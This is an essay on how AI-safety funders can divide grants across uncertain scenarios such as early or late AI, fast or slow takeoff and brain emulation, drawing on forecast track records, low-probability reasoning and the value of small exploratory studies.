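A plan for AI in 2028 can reasonably assume roughly the same American president, leading companies and technology. Ord points out how much of that could change by 2035. Nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models. By 2035, an investment bubble could have burst and brought down today's leading AI companies. China could have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from most of its chips, and unemployment caused by AI could have reached double figures and changed what voters will accept.

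Ord's best example of a policy whose value depends on when transformative AI arrives is the American limits on chip sales to China. If it arrives soon, the limits slow China down. If it arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry. Ord says the White House considered this when drafting the limits but was concentrating on shorter timelines.

A grant that relies on several likely assumptions can quickly become unlikely to pay off. Suppose it pays off only if a certain company stays in the lead and a certain party stays in power, and each has an independent 90% chance of lasting another year. The chance that both still hold is 66% after two years and 15% after nine.

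A funder who takes seriously the chance that advanced AI arrives later would be less keen on work tailored to one company's current systems, and more open to ideas that have no chance today. According to Forethought, investing in today's leading AI companies makes most sense if advanced AI comes soon, since over a longer period a crash could wipe out their value or rivals could overtake them. Forethought thinks building up AI safety research in China makes more sense if advanced AI comes later, because the work will take a long time and China is more likely to matter by then. Ord adds that in that case people should be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever runs today's companies and governments, and could spend less time on the daily AI news.

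More options also become available if AI arrives later. Ord told Wiblin that the longer AI takes, the more likely national or international projects are to replace companies at the frontier, and that mass unemployment could make slowing AI down popular with voters. He also thinks an agreement between the United States and China not to build superintelligence is more plausible than most people assume. He says many people who claim such an agreement couldn't be verified have thought about it for less than a day.

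He draws a comparison with the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to cut their numbers of nuclear bombers. Eventually someone suggested sawing the planes in half on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Countries might do the same with AI chips, each destroying an equal amount of computing power. Nobody would have proposed the bomber solution at the start, because governments first had to accept destroying planes they had already paid for. A donor could pay a few people to spend years on verification, but that grant looks useless to anyone who assumes that AI will arrive within months.

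### Work for a world with several AIs

Planning for fast takeoff usually also means planning for a single AI that gets far ahead of all others. In 2021, someone in the effective altruism movement who had believed in that scenario for years, and now half-believed in slow takeoff with many competing AIs, listed priorities for each. For fast takeoff, one priority was to persuade the few leading companies to care about safety, so that they would use the best research available when they got close to building such an AI. Another was to solve the technical problem as rigorously as possible, because there would be only one attempt. The writer also suggested perhaps warning governments, in case they took over the companies, but without encouraging them to do so.

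The second list was mostly worries. Companies would become harder to persuade as profits grew. Powerful private interests or AI-generated propaganda could stop governments from working properly, and competition could push every company to cut corners. Technical work might need less rigour, since people would have more than one attempt. The writer had much less idea what to do about any of this, probably because the field had spent years on one scenario and hardly any time on the others.

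An alignment researcher who replied thought the two lists should overlap more. Safety research helps in both cases, especially if it makes safety cheap. If a safe AI costs 1% more to build than an unsafe one, a single leading project might pay the extra, and so might a dozen competitors. If it needs a hundred times the computing power, neither is likely to. The researcher also doubted that people could leave the problem until a slow takeoff began. If takeoff lasts ten years and the research takes eleven, the extra money and people that Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected would come too late. Some steps take time however many people work on them, such as persuading doubters to accept new ideas and getting governments and standards committees to act.

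Another reply is that slow takeoff may not make companies harder to persuade, because it allows more time for small accidents that frighten customers and regulators, and because companies have their own reasons to want a product that behaves well. This is plausible, but it depends on someone being ready to use those accidents to get regulation passed. A funder who expected AI to go from harmless to overwhelming in a week would skip that kind of preparation.

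Technical research done to prepare for a single AI that develops quickly would still be reasonably useful if many AIs developed slowly instead. But plans for the fast scenario include hardly any work on the balance of power among companies, governments and AI systems, so a field that plans only for fast takeoff may not do that work at all.

### The cost of naming a date

A default scenario tends to acquire a date, which may pass without AI arriving. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt warned that if work on early AI grew too large and made its supporters seem certain, they would look foolish when AI didn't arrive on time, and would find it harder to get attention for the likelier scenario in which AI came later. He thought people could guard against this.

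Kokotajlo and his colleagues meant *AI 2027* as an illustration, but Ord says a vast number of people heard of it and many news outlets reported it as a precise prediction. The year was Kokotajlo's median estimate when the team started writing. By publication his median had moved to 2028, but the team kept the original date because, a co-author later explained, redoing a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work. Ord expects that some people will treat the whole field as discredited if 2027 passes without the scenario coming true.

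One problem is that audiences hear a named year as a promise. Ord cites Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts at nearly all mental work. The most likely single year is 2028, but the chance that such AI exists by then is only 27%. So anyone who announces the most likely year will probably be wrong, even if the forecast is sound. Ord would rather tell people that leading forecasters can't rule out AI's arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040.

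One reader defended the early date by arguing that people need to hear about a serious risk that could arrive much sooner than they expect, even if the chance is under 50%. This is a good reason to talk about 2027, but it applies equally to a warning that includes the odds.

The expected date of AGI can also change quickly. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls recording a video about why so many experts had come to expect AGI later than they had a year before. By the time he published it, they were already moving back towards earlier dates. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later. A funder who followed the prevailing date would have favoured slow projects and then quick ones within a few months, and anyone with a three-year grant could hardly have adjusted in time.

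### Is the field leaning too far, or not far enough?

Greenblatt agrees with Ord that people should spread their probabilities over a wide range of dates, but still thinks most of them should focus on AI arriving early. He thinks effort goes further there, partly because those scenarios are neglected. Less will also have changed by then, so people can aim their work better. Early arrival is riskier, and he thinks most kinds of work do more good in riskier worlds. People also think more realistically about things that are close. He gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years, and deferring to other experts doesn't move him much towards later dates.

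His last argument is that work aimed at early AI should remain useful and do little harm if AI comes later, whereas work aimed at late AI is less useful if AI comes early. Suppose early work keeps 60% of its value in the late scenario, and late work keeps only 20% of its value in the early one. If a dollar is otherwise equally useful in both scenarios, early work is better whenever the probability of early AI is above one third. Early work is then better at Greenblatt's odds of 50%, and late work is better at Ord's odds of 20%. If a dollar instead does three times as much good when AI comes early, early work is better even at Ord's odds.

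So the disagreement depends on the 60% at least as much as on the date. That figure is probably about right for general research on how to control AI systems, and too high for a campaign built around the current heads of three companies. Ord's warnings about a changed world are reasons to use a lower figure for any work that depends on particular people, firms or laws.

One reader doubted that plans for early AI do little harm. The reader said AI companies justify racing ahead by arguing that AI is coming soon anyway and that responsible people should be at the front. If so, planning for an early date could help bring it about. Cotton-Barratt and Ord made the same point in saying that strategy can change the odds.

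Greenblatt was mostly talking about how skilled people should spend their time, so his view is compatible with Forethought's advice that funders focus on dates nearer to 2035. He also has some sympathy for the view that work on the quality of the future has more leverage at later dates.

Michael Dickens, who also replied to Ord, thinks the field prepares too little for early AI. He says it spends too much on making AI safe and not enough on buying time. The sooner AI comes, the less likely researchers are to finish the safety work, so a hedge against an early date would include more effort to delay it.

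Dickens (2025) is just as worried about research on the problems that would remain even if AI did what its makers wanted, such as mass unemployment, the welfare of AI systems or mistakes about ethics. In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, he compares them with philosophical problems that have seen little progress in 300 years, and he doesn't expect much more in the next ten years. He says he has seen almost no research reports on how anyone would solve them if AI came soon.

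Dickens adds that there are several of these problems and that getting even one wrong could be catastrophic. If, for illustration, there were five independent problems, each with a 50% chance of being solved, the chance of solving all five would be about 3%. A research programme that raised the chance for one problem to 60% would increase the overall chance only to 3.75%, while extra time that raised all five to 60% would increase it to almost 8%. This is why he favours a pause in AI development, though he doubts that people can achieve one or that it would be enough.

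A reader objected that AI as capable as people should be able to solve any problem that people could. Dickens expects AI to become good at AI research before it becomes good at philosophy, so it could far surpass human level before anyone has solved the philosophical problems. Another reader, who was researching one of these problems, also wanted a global pause but had no idea what one person could do to bring it about. A small funder may not know either, but can at least pay someone else to work on it.

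Ord and Dickens could both be right, because the field could talk mostly about early AI while doing much of its research as if decades remained. Dickens's complaint also fits Cotton-Barratt and Ord's suspicion that the field had absorbed the argument for technical work on the default scenario and neglected the argument for changing which scenario happens.

### Nobody has counted

No published count divides grants or researchers by the scenario they would help in. The claim that the field concentrates on fast takeoff or early AI is an assertion by well-placed people, most of whom admit this. Ord bases his claim on seeing many more pleas for work on very short timelines than on long ones, and says he isn't sure, because it is hard to know the whole portfolio. Cotton-Barratt and Ord wrote only that it "seems to us" the field focused on fast takeoff. Published totals don't settle the question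 either, because they aren't split by scenario. Coefficient Giving's $351 million for 2025, for example, combines technical safety, security and field-building, all of which could serve several scenarios.

The closest thing to data is a survey of opinions. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field answered questions before an invitation-only summit. The median respondent gave an even chance that AI could do more than 90% of jobs by 2033, and only 22% gave a date of 2030 or earlier, so the group had not bet everything on the next two years. Of the 59, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, which suggests that they thought the field was neglecting it. The group leaned slightly towards fewer resources for preventing AI itself from taking over, but those who expected such AI by 2032 leaned towards more. Beliefs about the date therefore seem to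 affect how people would divide resources.

One critic of the survey pointed out that its organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, and had given them essays promoting some of the priorities they later endorsed. An organiser answered that many had probably replied before reading much. In any case, people's views on what the field should fund are poor evidence of what it does fund.

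Grants are hard to count by scenario because some help in more than one. If 30 of 100 grants help only if AI comes early, 20 help only if it comes late, and 50 help in both cases, one person could truthfully say that 80% serve early AI and another that 70% serve late AI. An honest count would have to report all three groups, along with when each grant's benefits begin and which companies or governments must still be in place for it to work. A small donor can ask the people behind a dozen recent grants about those two conditions in an afternoon or two, and would then know more about how the field divides its money than anyone has published.

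## How far scenario probabilities can be trusted

A donor who knows where the money goes still needs a probability for each scenario, and published probabilities have changed a lot in ten years. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt wrote that almost everyone thought AI was much less likely to arrive within 20 years than in the 50 years after that. His median for the first 20 years was 18%, taken from eight estimates that ranged from about 15% to 63%.

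In September 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. He thought that technology advances mostly by many small steps, in which case an average wait of two centuries would leave hardly any chance of AI arriving much sooner. If AI instead depended on one big discovery that could come at any time, the same average wait would mean a 0.5% chance each year, or about 8% by 2035. He also saw no sign that the AI boom of the 2010s differed from earlier ones.

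The table sets these views beside more recent ones. The milestones differ, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Central estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford researchers, 2015 | roughly human-level AI | 18% within 20 years, if it comes within 70 | 15% to 63% between individuals |
| Hanson, 2019 | human-level AI | at least a century away | perhaps several centuries |
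| Kokotajlo, as Ord reports him in 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all mental work | 2030 | 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over if its aims were bad, and that doubles the pace of science | 2038 | 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |

Ord also reports the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that the meaning of "short timelines" has changed. Before ChatGPT it meant 10 to 20 years, which is now the estimate of many people who defend long timelines. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the average forecast of the time until human-level AI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years.

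Kokotajlo's forecast is less extreme than his reputation suggests. Ord divides it by American presidential terms, with 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. Kokotajlo, the best-known advocate of short timelines, thought this kind of AI nearly as likely to come after January 2037 as before January 2029. A donor who prepared only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the forecast's probability.

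### Most forecasters expected too little

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but assuming that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have produced good forecasts.

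The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd was bolder and gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd also predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

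Forecasters did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasts for 2025 with what happened. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was the only benchmark with a serious miss, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. This is compatible with the worse record over longer periods, because a small error in the rate of progress has little effect in one year but a large effect over several.

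The misses also have a common cause. Todd explains that AI had been improving faster since 2024, and that many of his forecasts assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, which made several of them too low at once. Similarly, if a funder is wrong about how fast AI improves, the probabilities for early AI, a long plateau and brain emulation are all wrong together, and averaging across them doesn't help.

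Forecasters did much better on the economy. Todd and most others expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, similarly separates the prediction that AI will get much better quickly, which has come true, from the prediction that it will transform the world, which so far has not. Most of the scenarios that funders care about depend on both, so a good record on benchmarks only partly supports a forecaster's view of takeoff.

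### The newest estimates of takeoff

The estimates of takeoff speed changed more in November 2026 than in the year before. In December 2025 the forecaster Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would come within a year of AI fully taking over coding, and a 60% chance that it would come within three years. These figures are in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which estimates both timelines and takeoff.

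According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI helping with the research.

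Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The term means roughly that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Suppose the first chance is 60%, an illustrative figure, and the second is 50%. Then in five out of six futures where the AI researcher arrives in 2027, the more general AI arrives the same year, which would be a fast takeoff, lasting months.

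There are several reasons not to treat scenario probabilities as settled. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the published version, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought that version was missing too much to be convincing. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites internal OpenAI and Google figures on how staff actually use AI. Between June and October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems could reliably finish in real work grew far more slowly than benchmark trends predicted. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks others are wrong to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, and that a plan that fails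 if AI takes longer is a bad one.

Forecasters inside the field also moved their dates in both directions within a year. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. By November, Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. A funder making a three-year grant should expect the leading forecasts to move by at least a year or two before the grant ends.

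### Which unlikely scenarios came good

Early AI is the clearest case. Ord's median of 2038 is later than most recent forecasts, but only three years after the end of the window in which the Oxford researchers gave AI an 18% chance of arriving. Opinion has also shifted towards fast takeoff. Hanson told AI Impacts that people overestimated its likelihood, though he did not give it zero probability, and some of the best-known forecasters now expect something close to it. But this is only a change of opinion, since nobody has yet seen a takeoff, whereas the progress in mathematics has already happened.

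A negotiated pause is now an ordinary political topic. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive called for a voluntary global slowdown, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while the head of Nvidia and President Trump did not. Support for a voluntary slowdown is still far from a verified treaty. Brain emulation has become less likely to arrive before advanced AI, as it does whenever AI timelines shorten.

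Early AI doesn't show that unlikely scenarios tend to come true. If ten funders each back a different scenario with an independent 10% chance, there is a 65% chance that at least one comes true. People will then hear about that success, but few will look for the scenarios that failed.

Highly respected experts have also made wrong predictions. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize, predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026), an opinion piece against regulating AI, quotes his explanation that cheaper scans led hospitals to do more of them, and that he had based his idea of the job on one former student who only read images and never talked to patients. He was broadly right about the technology, since regulators have approved around a hundred AI systems that read scans, but wrong about its effect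 on radiologists. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. AI Futures Project reasonably counts him among the early forecasters whose predictions have held up well compared with those of their contemporaries, but a donor who had acted on the 2010 date would have been far too early.

A forecaster's complete record is more useful than a list of successes. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions for the following year, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A funder could ask for a similar record from any forecaster whose probabilities support a grant application.

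### How broadly to draw a scenario

Even a perfect forecaster can give very different probabilities for what sounds like the same scenario, depending on how much detail it includes. A story with 12 steps, each 70% likely given the ones before, has a 1.4% chance of happening exactly as written. Such stories also tend to have events happen too quickly. Someone planning a project step by step may estimate four months, because no single delay is likely, but still expect the whole project to take six.

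*AI 2027* shows both effects. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities they had predicted were growing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. By the November estimate, the acceleration from AI doing research is five months ahead of the scenario. The detailed scenario's numbers were wrong, but the broader family of scenarios in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research has become more likely.

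The same care applies to Hanson's claim that his book on brain emulation would be useful in at least 10% of all futures, and in at least 30% of those where his key assumptions held. His bet on emulation breaks even at a probability of one in eleven, about 9%. If he thought emulation was no more likely than that, and both minimums are treated as exact, futures with emulation account for at most 2.7 of the 10 percentage points. The other 7.3 or more would have to come from futures in which his assumptions fail but the economics still helps. A funder who counted only futures with emulation would then miss at least 73% of the futures in which the book is useful.

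Splitting a scenario into smaller ones also changes the ideal budget. Suppose a field has a 90% scenario and a 10% scenario with equal stakes, and someone divides the 10% scenario into ten versions of 1% each. The planner's formula from earlier, share ∝ (p × v)^(1/η), then gives these combined totals for the ten versions.

| Total returns grow like | Share for one 10% scenario | Combined share for ten 1% scenarios |
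|---|---|---|
| the square root of spending (η = 0.5) | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| the logarithm of spending (η = 1) | 10% | 10% |
| a curve with a ceiling (η = 2) | 25% | 51% |

Both columns describe the same future. The formula assumes that money spent on one version does nothing for the others, which is false if the same research would help in all ten. This is a practical reason to define scenarios by the preparations they call for. Sandberg's review of Hanson's book, on the same page as *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*, suggests looking for the smallest changes to a scenario's assumptions that radically change its outcome. A funder can adapt this by changing one assumption at a time and stopping at the first change that would affect which grants to make.

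Both numbers in the p/R rule must also describe the same scenario. In the earlier invented example (60% and $200 million for the default, 3% and $2 million for emulation), a dollar for emulation does five times as much good as a dollar for the default. Suppose an applicant points out that only $100,000 of the $2 million has gone to the case where China develops emulation first. Dividing the full 3% by $100,000 makes this work look 100 times as good as the default. But if the Chinese case has only a 0.15% chance, the work is five times as good, and less than that if the other $1.9 million would help in China too.

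### When the estimate itself is wrong

Some people give odd scenarios extremely low probabilities. In 2015 a group at Oxford published a calculator for judging how much AI risk matters, and readers complained that its lowest option for the chance of dangerous superintelligence this century was 0.01%, when they wanted one in a million. The blogger behind Slate Star Codex replied that a person who claims such odds about AI must be able to make a million similar predictions about technology and get only one wrong. In experiments with true-or-false questions, people who put their chance of being wrong at one in a million were wrong about 5% of the time.

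Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg gave this a general form in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper about risks with low probabilities and high stakes. Let X be the event and A the claim that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A calculation gives only the first probability on the right, P(X | A). If that probability is tiny, the total depends almost entirely on the chance that the argument is flawed and on how likely the event would be in that case. The paper's examples of flawed arguments include the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo in 1954, which was more than twice as powerful as its designers expected because they had overlooked a nuclear reaction.

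The correction matters much more for small probabilities than for large ones. Suppose a funder estimates a probability of 5%, but there is a 10% chance that the reasoning is wrong and the true figure is 20%. The corrected estimate is 6.5%. If the estimate is 0.5%, with a 10% chance that the true figure is 5%, the corrected estimate is 0.95%, nearly double. In the emulation example, that increase is enough to change where the donor gives, because the break-even probability is 0.6%. If the estimate is one in a million, even a 1% chance that the true figure is 1% raises it about a hundredfold, to about one in 10,000.

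Errors in the other direction barely change estimates this low. If there were instead a 10% chance that the 0.5% scenario is really 0.1% likely, the estimate would fall only to 0.46%. So a funder who is unsure should usually raise very low probabilities and lower very high ones, including near-certainty about the default.

Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's findings that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If they had allowed a 20% chance that the model was badly wrong, and a 30% chance of such a speed-up in that case, their overall estimate would have been about 9%. Seeing the speed-up would then have raised the chance that the model was wrong from 20% to about 65%.

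But a forecaster who allows for error still doesn't know which way the error goes. In December 2025, Lifland moved his central date from late 2030 to mid-2032, largely because he feared unknown mistakes in the model. Evidence since then suggests he should have moved it the other way. Other well-informed people were also surprised. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Someone who distrusts a model should spread probability more widely on both sides of its answer, raising the estimated chance of both very early and very late AI.

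Allowing for mistakes may raise a funder's estimate for a scenario from one in a million to one in 10,000, but it may do the same for a thousand other neglected scenarios, and the formula gives no way to choose among them. Some tiny probabilities are also justified. Slate Star Codex gives the example of a lottery ticket, which has less than a one-in-a-million chance of winning because there are so many others like it. A brain emulation story with every detail fixed is unlikely for the same reason, but that reason doesn't apply to the claim that nobody will ever emulate a brain.

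### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

A probability of one in a million can still matter if the stakes are high enough, and philosophers disagree about how far to take this reasoning. In Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), which develops a puzzle by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a fantastic reward later. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. But the mugger can always promise more, and if Pascal decides by multiplying probability by value, some promise will be large enough to make him hand over the wallet.

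A grant applicant can use the same tactic as the mugger in Pascal's mugging by claiming a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a trillion trillion lives. Hanson suggested one defence in the early discussion of the puzzle. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of an enormous number of others, so a claim that you are in that position becomes less likely as the number of lives grows. If the probability falls as fast as the promised payoff grows, a bigger promise does not raise the expected value.

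Fanaticism is the view that a chance of a good outcome, however small, is better than any guaranteed good if the outcome is valuable enough. Hayden Wilkinson defends it in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), partly with an argument that proceeds by small steps. Suppose a donor will always halve the chance of success to make the payoff ten times as large. Starting from a 5% chance, 16 such trades bring the chance below one in a million, with a payoff 10^16 times the original. To avoid this, the donor has to refuse at least one of the trades, even though every trade has the same terms. Wilkinson also argues that some ways of rejecting fanaticism have strange results, such as making the right choice today depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt.

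Bradley Monton, by contrast, argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people may treat probabilities below some threshold as zero, and that the threshold is partly a matter of personal attitude. His own is about one in two quadrillion. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed a much higher threshold of one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man in his fifties would die on a given day.

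If a donor ignores probabilities below some threshold, what they ignore depends on how finely they divide up a scenario. A scenario with a 1% chance might consist of 10,000 detailed versions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. A donor who ignores such chances version by version will ignore the whole 1%. Petra Kosonen raises a more formal objection in *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps* (2024). A person who rounds small probabilities down to zero breaks a standard rule of rational choice called independence, under which adding the same third possibility to two options shouldn't change which is better. A trader can therefore lead this person through a series of trades that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Kosonen has also argued that ignoring tiny probabilities would not defeat the case for caring about the far future, though many people assume the case depends on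 them.

The dispute affects funders less than one might expect, because a scenario's probability is not the chance that a grant makes the difference. Suppose a $500,000 grant has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a disaster if the scenario it is meant for occurs. The chance that the grant matters is then six in a million for a default scenario with a 60% probability, and three in ten million for a scenario with a 3% probability. Buffon's threshold would rule out both grants, and Monton's would rule out neither. A donor who objects to tiny chances of mattering therefore has as much reason to stop funding work on fast takeoff as work on emulation, and as much reason not to vote.

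Fanaticism also needs payoffs that can grow without limit. In most comparisons between AI scenarios, roughly the same thing is at stake, which is how well the long-term future goes. In the example, a one-in-a-million scenario with $2 million would match the default only if its leverage per dollar were 6,000 times what ordinary arithmetic gives it. It is hard to see where that extra leverage could come from if losing control of AI in the default scenario is already close to the worst outcome. Owners could copy emulated workers at will, but ordinary AI systems are just as easy to copy, so emulation wouldn't necessarily produce far more minds.

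### One path among very many

Another objection is that picking any one scenario is arbitrary. In *Shouldn't we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?*, the blogger strangecosmos argues that AI safety advocates use the idea of precaution to support much more specific assumptions about the kind of AI, the danger and who will deal with it. Someone who asked for $100,000 to study how the *Tao Te Ching* could reduce AI risk, just in case it saved the world, would likewise be asking people to believe more than that precaution is wise. If nobody knows how advanced AI will work, there could be hundreds of possible designs, and preparing for one of them looks like buying a single lottery ticket.

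The blogger would spend low millions on finding out whether the danger is real, and more if evidence accumulated. People in the 1890s who feared city-destroying bombs could have done almost nothing about accidental explosions, because they didn't know the physics. Hanson made the same point to AI Impacts, using the example of people in the year 1000 trying to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. In 2019 he thought it was too early to build a field around AI risk.

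This argument is strong when a scenario is far away and nobody knows its mechanism. But it depends on the date, and Hanson's date now looks at least several decades too late. It also assumes that all possible paths are equally likely, but current AI systems are strong evidence for some of them. Slate Star Codex points out that about 150 million Americans were eligible to become president in 2016, but Hillary Clinton's chance was obviously not one in 150 million. A grant also doesn't have to fit a single path. Work on checking whether countries are following an agreement about AI chips would be useful for many designs, whereas a method for one kind of brain scanner would not.

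For the donor with $500,000, these arguments have different consequences at different probabilities. The table assumes the funding levels in the emulation example.

| Argument | Scenario at 5% | Scenario at 0.5% | Scenario at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate may be wrong | The choice hardly changes | The choice can flip, so the estimate is worth improving | The stated figure is nearly meaningless |
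| Pascal's mugging | Not a concern | Not a concern | A concern if the case rests on the size of the payoff |
| Wilkinson's fanaticism | Fund it, at about eight times the value of the default | Fund it if its leverage is 1.2 times what the example assumes | Fund it only if its leverage is 6,000 times that |
| Monton's threshold | Count it in full | Count it in full | Count it in full, unless the donor's threshold is much higher than his |
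| Kosonen's objection to thresholds | No threshold is likely to reach it | Ignoring it would be hard to defend | Ignoring it can lead to a sure loss, so compare its value instead |
| The choice of path is arbitrary | Ask what evidence singles it out | Prefer work that helps on several paths | Fund only work that also helps in likelier scenarios |

A scenario at 5% is an ordinary bet, and the philosophical worries about tiny probabilities don't apply to it. At 0.5%, the donor's problem is mostly measurement, because the estimate is so close to the break-even point. At one in a million, the donor can decline to fund it without taking a side on fanaticism, since the leverage needed to justify funding would be thousands of times higher than anyone has good reason to expect.

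## How to choose which scenarios to explore

When a scenario's probability is close to the break-even point, a better estimate of it can be worth more than extra work on the scenario itself. A funder can get that estimate through an exploration grant, a small grant that might pay one person for a few months to find out whether the scenario deserves larger ones. The funder only has to think that the answer might change where the rest of the money goes, not that the scenario is a good bet.

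### What a small study is worth

Suppose a donor has $550,000 and would normally spend all of it on ordinary work for the default scenario. For $50,000, the donor could first pay for a study of a neglected scenario. There is a chance q that the study will turn up grants ten times as good as the ordinary ones, and the other $500,000 would then go to those. If it finds nothing, the donor goes back to the default and has lost $50,000. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The study is worth paying for if

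q × $500,000 × (10 − 1) > $50,000

which means that q has to be above about 1.1%. The threshold depends heavily on how much money is waiting for the answer:

| Money that would follow the finding | Chance needed if the new grants are 10 times as good | Chance needed if they are twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 0.11% | 1% |
| $500,000 | 1.1% | 10% |
| $100,000 | 5.6% | 50% |
| None | The study never pays | The study never pays |

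A donor whose whole budget is the $50,000 is in the last row, so the study does good only if other people act on it. Suppose the study has a 5% chance of finding the better grants, and if it does, there is a 20% chance that other funders move $5 million to them. The expected gain is $450,000, nine times the cost. If the chance that other funders move the money is only 1%, the expected gain is $22,500, and the donor should give the $50,000 to the default instead. Before paying for the study, the donor should therefore ask its likely readers what finding would change their minds.

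Studies can also be wrong. Suppose 5% of neglected scenarios contain grants ten times as good as the default, and the other 95% contain grants half as good. A study that identifies 80% of the good scenarios and wrongly recommends 20% of the others is worth about $132,500 to the donor with $500,000 left, well above its price. If it wrongly recommends 60% of the others, it is worth $37,500.

People who spend months on a scenario tend to end up believing in it, which can lead them to make false recommendations. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a paper on how security planners use fiction and scenarios, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) warn that working through a future makes it feel more likely. They repeat the observation that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, which was highly unlikely. Preparing for such an attack meant keeping missiles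 on hair-trigger alert, which made an accidental war more likely.

One proposed approach is, in part, to stay close to what existing technology and institutions can do, and to avoid assumptions such as humanity soon reaching the "singularity". A funder who followed this advice in 2020 would have ruled out something close to what several leading forecasters now expect. It seems safer to let people study strange scenarios and pay someone else a few thousand dollars to criticize the results.

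### Hanson's procedure

Hanson's rule from earlier was to list the scenarios by probability, start by dividing effort in proportion, and adjust cautiously once people know how extreme each one is. In the same 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he added that even when it is too early to put much effort into a problem, a few people should be checking whether that has changed. He thought a dozen might be enough for AI risk, or perhaps a hundred if their work also advanced other subjects, such as decision theory. He would never cut the number to zero because he thought only people who know a problem well can tell when it has become urgent.

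One view is that most of the effort should wait, because building a field makes sense only when the time it takes roughly matches the time left before anyone needs it. This is good advice when dates are stable, but forecasts for human-level AI have moved by decades within a few years. Someone who planned to wait until ten years remained to start a field that takes ten years to build would have started too late.

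Dividing effort among scenarios in proportion to their probability is a starting rule for the field as a whole. A small funder who copied it would give an unlikely scenario too little for a proper study. Such a funder can make better use of the list by looking for scenarios that lack even the few people they would get under the rule.

### How much to spend on learning the odds

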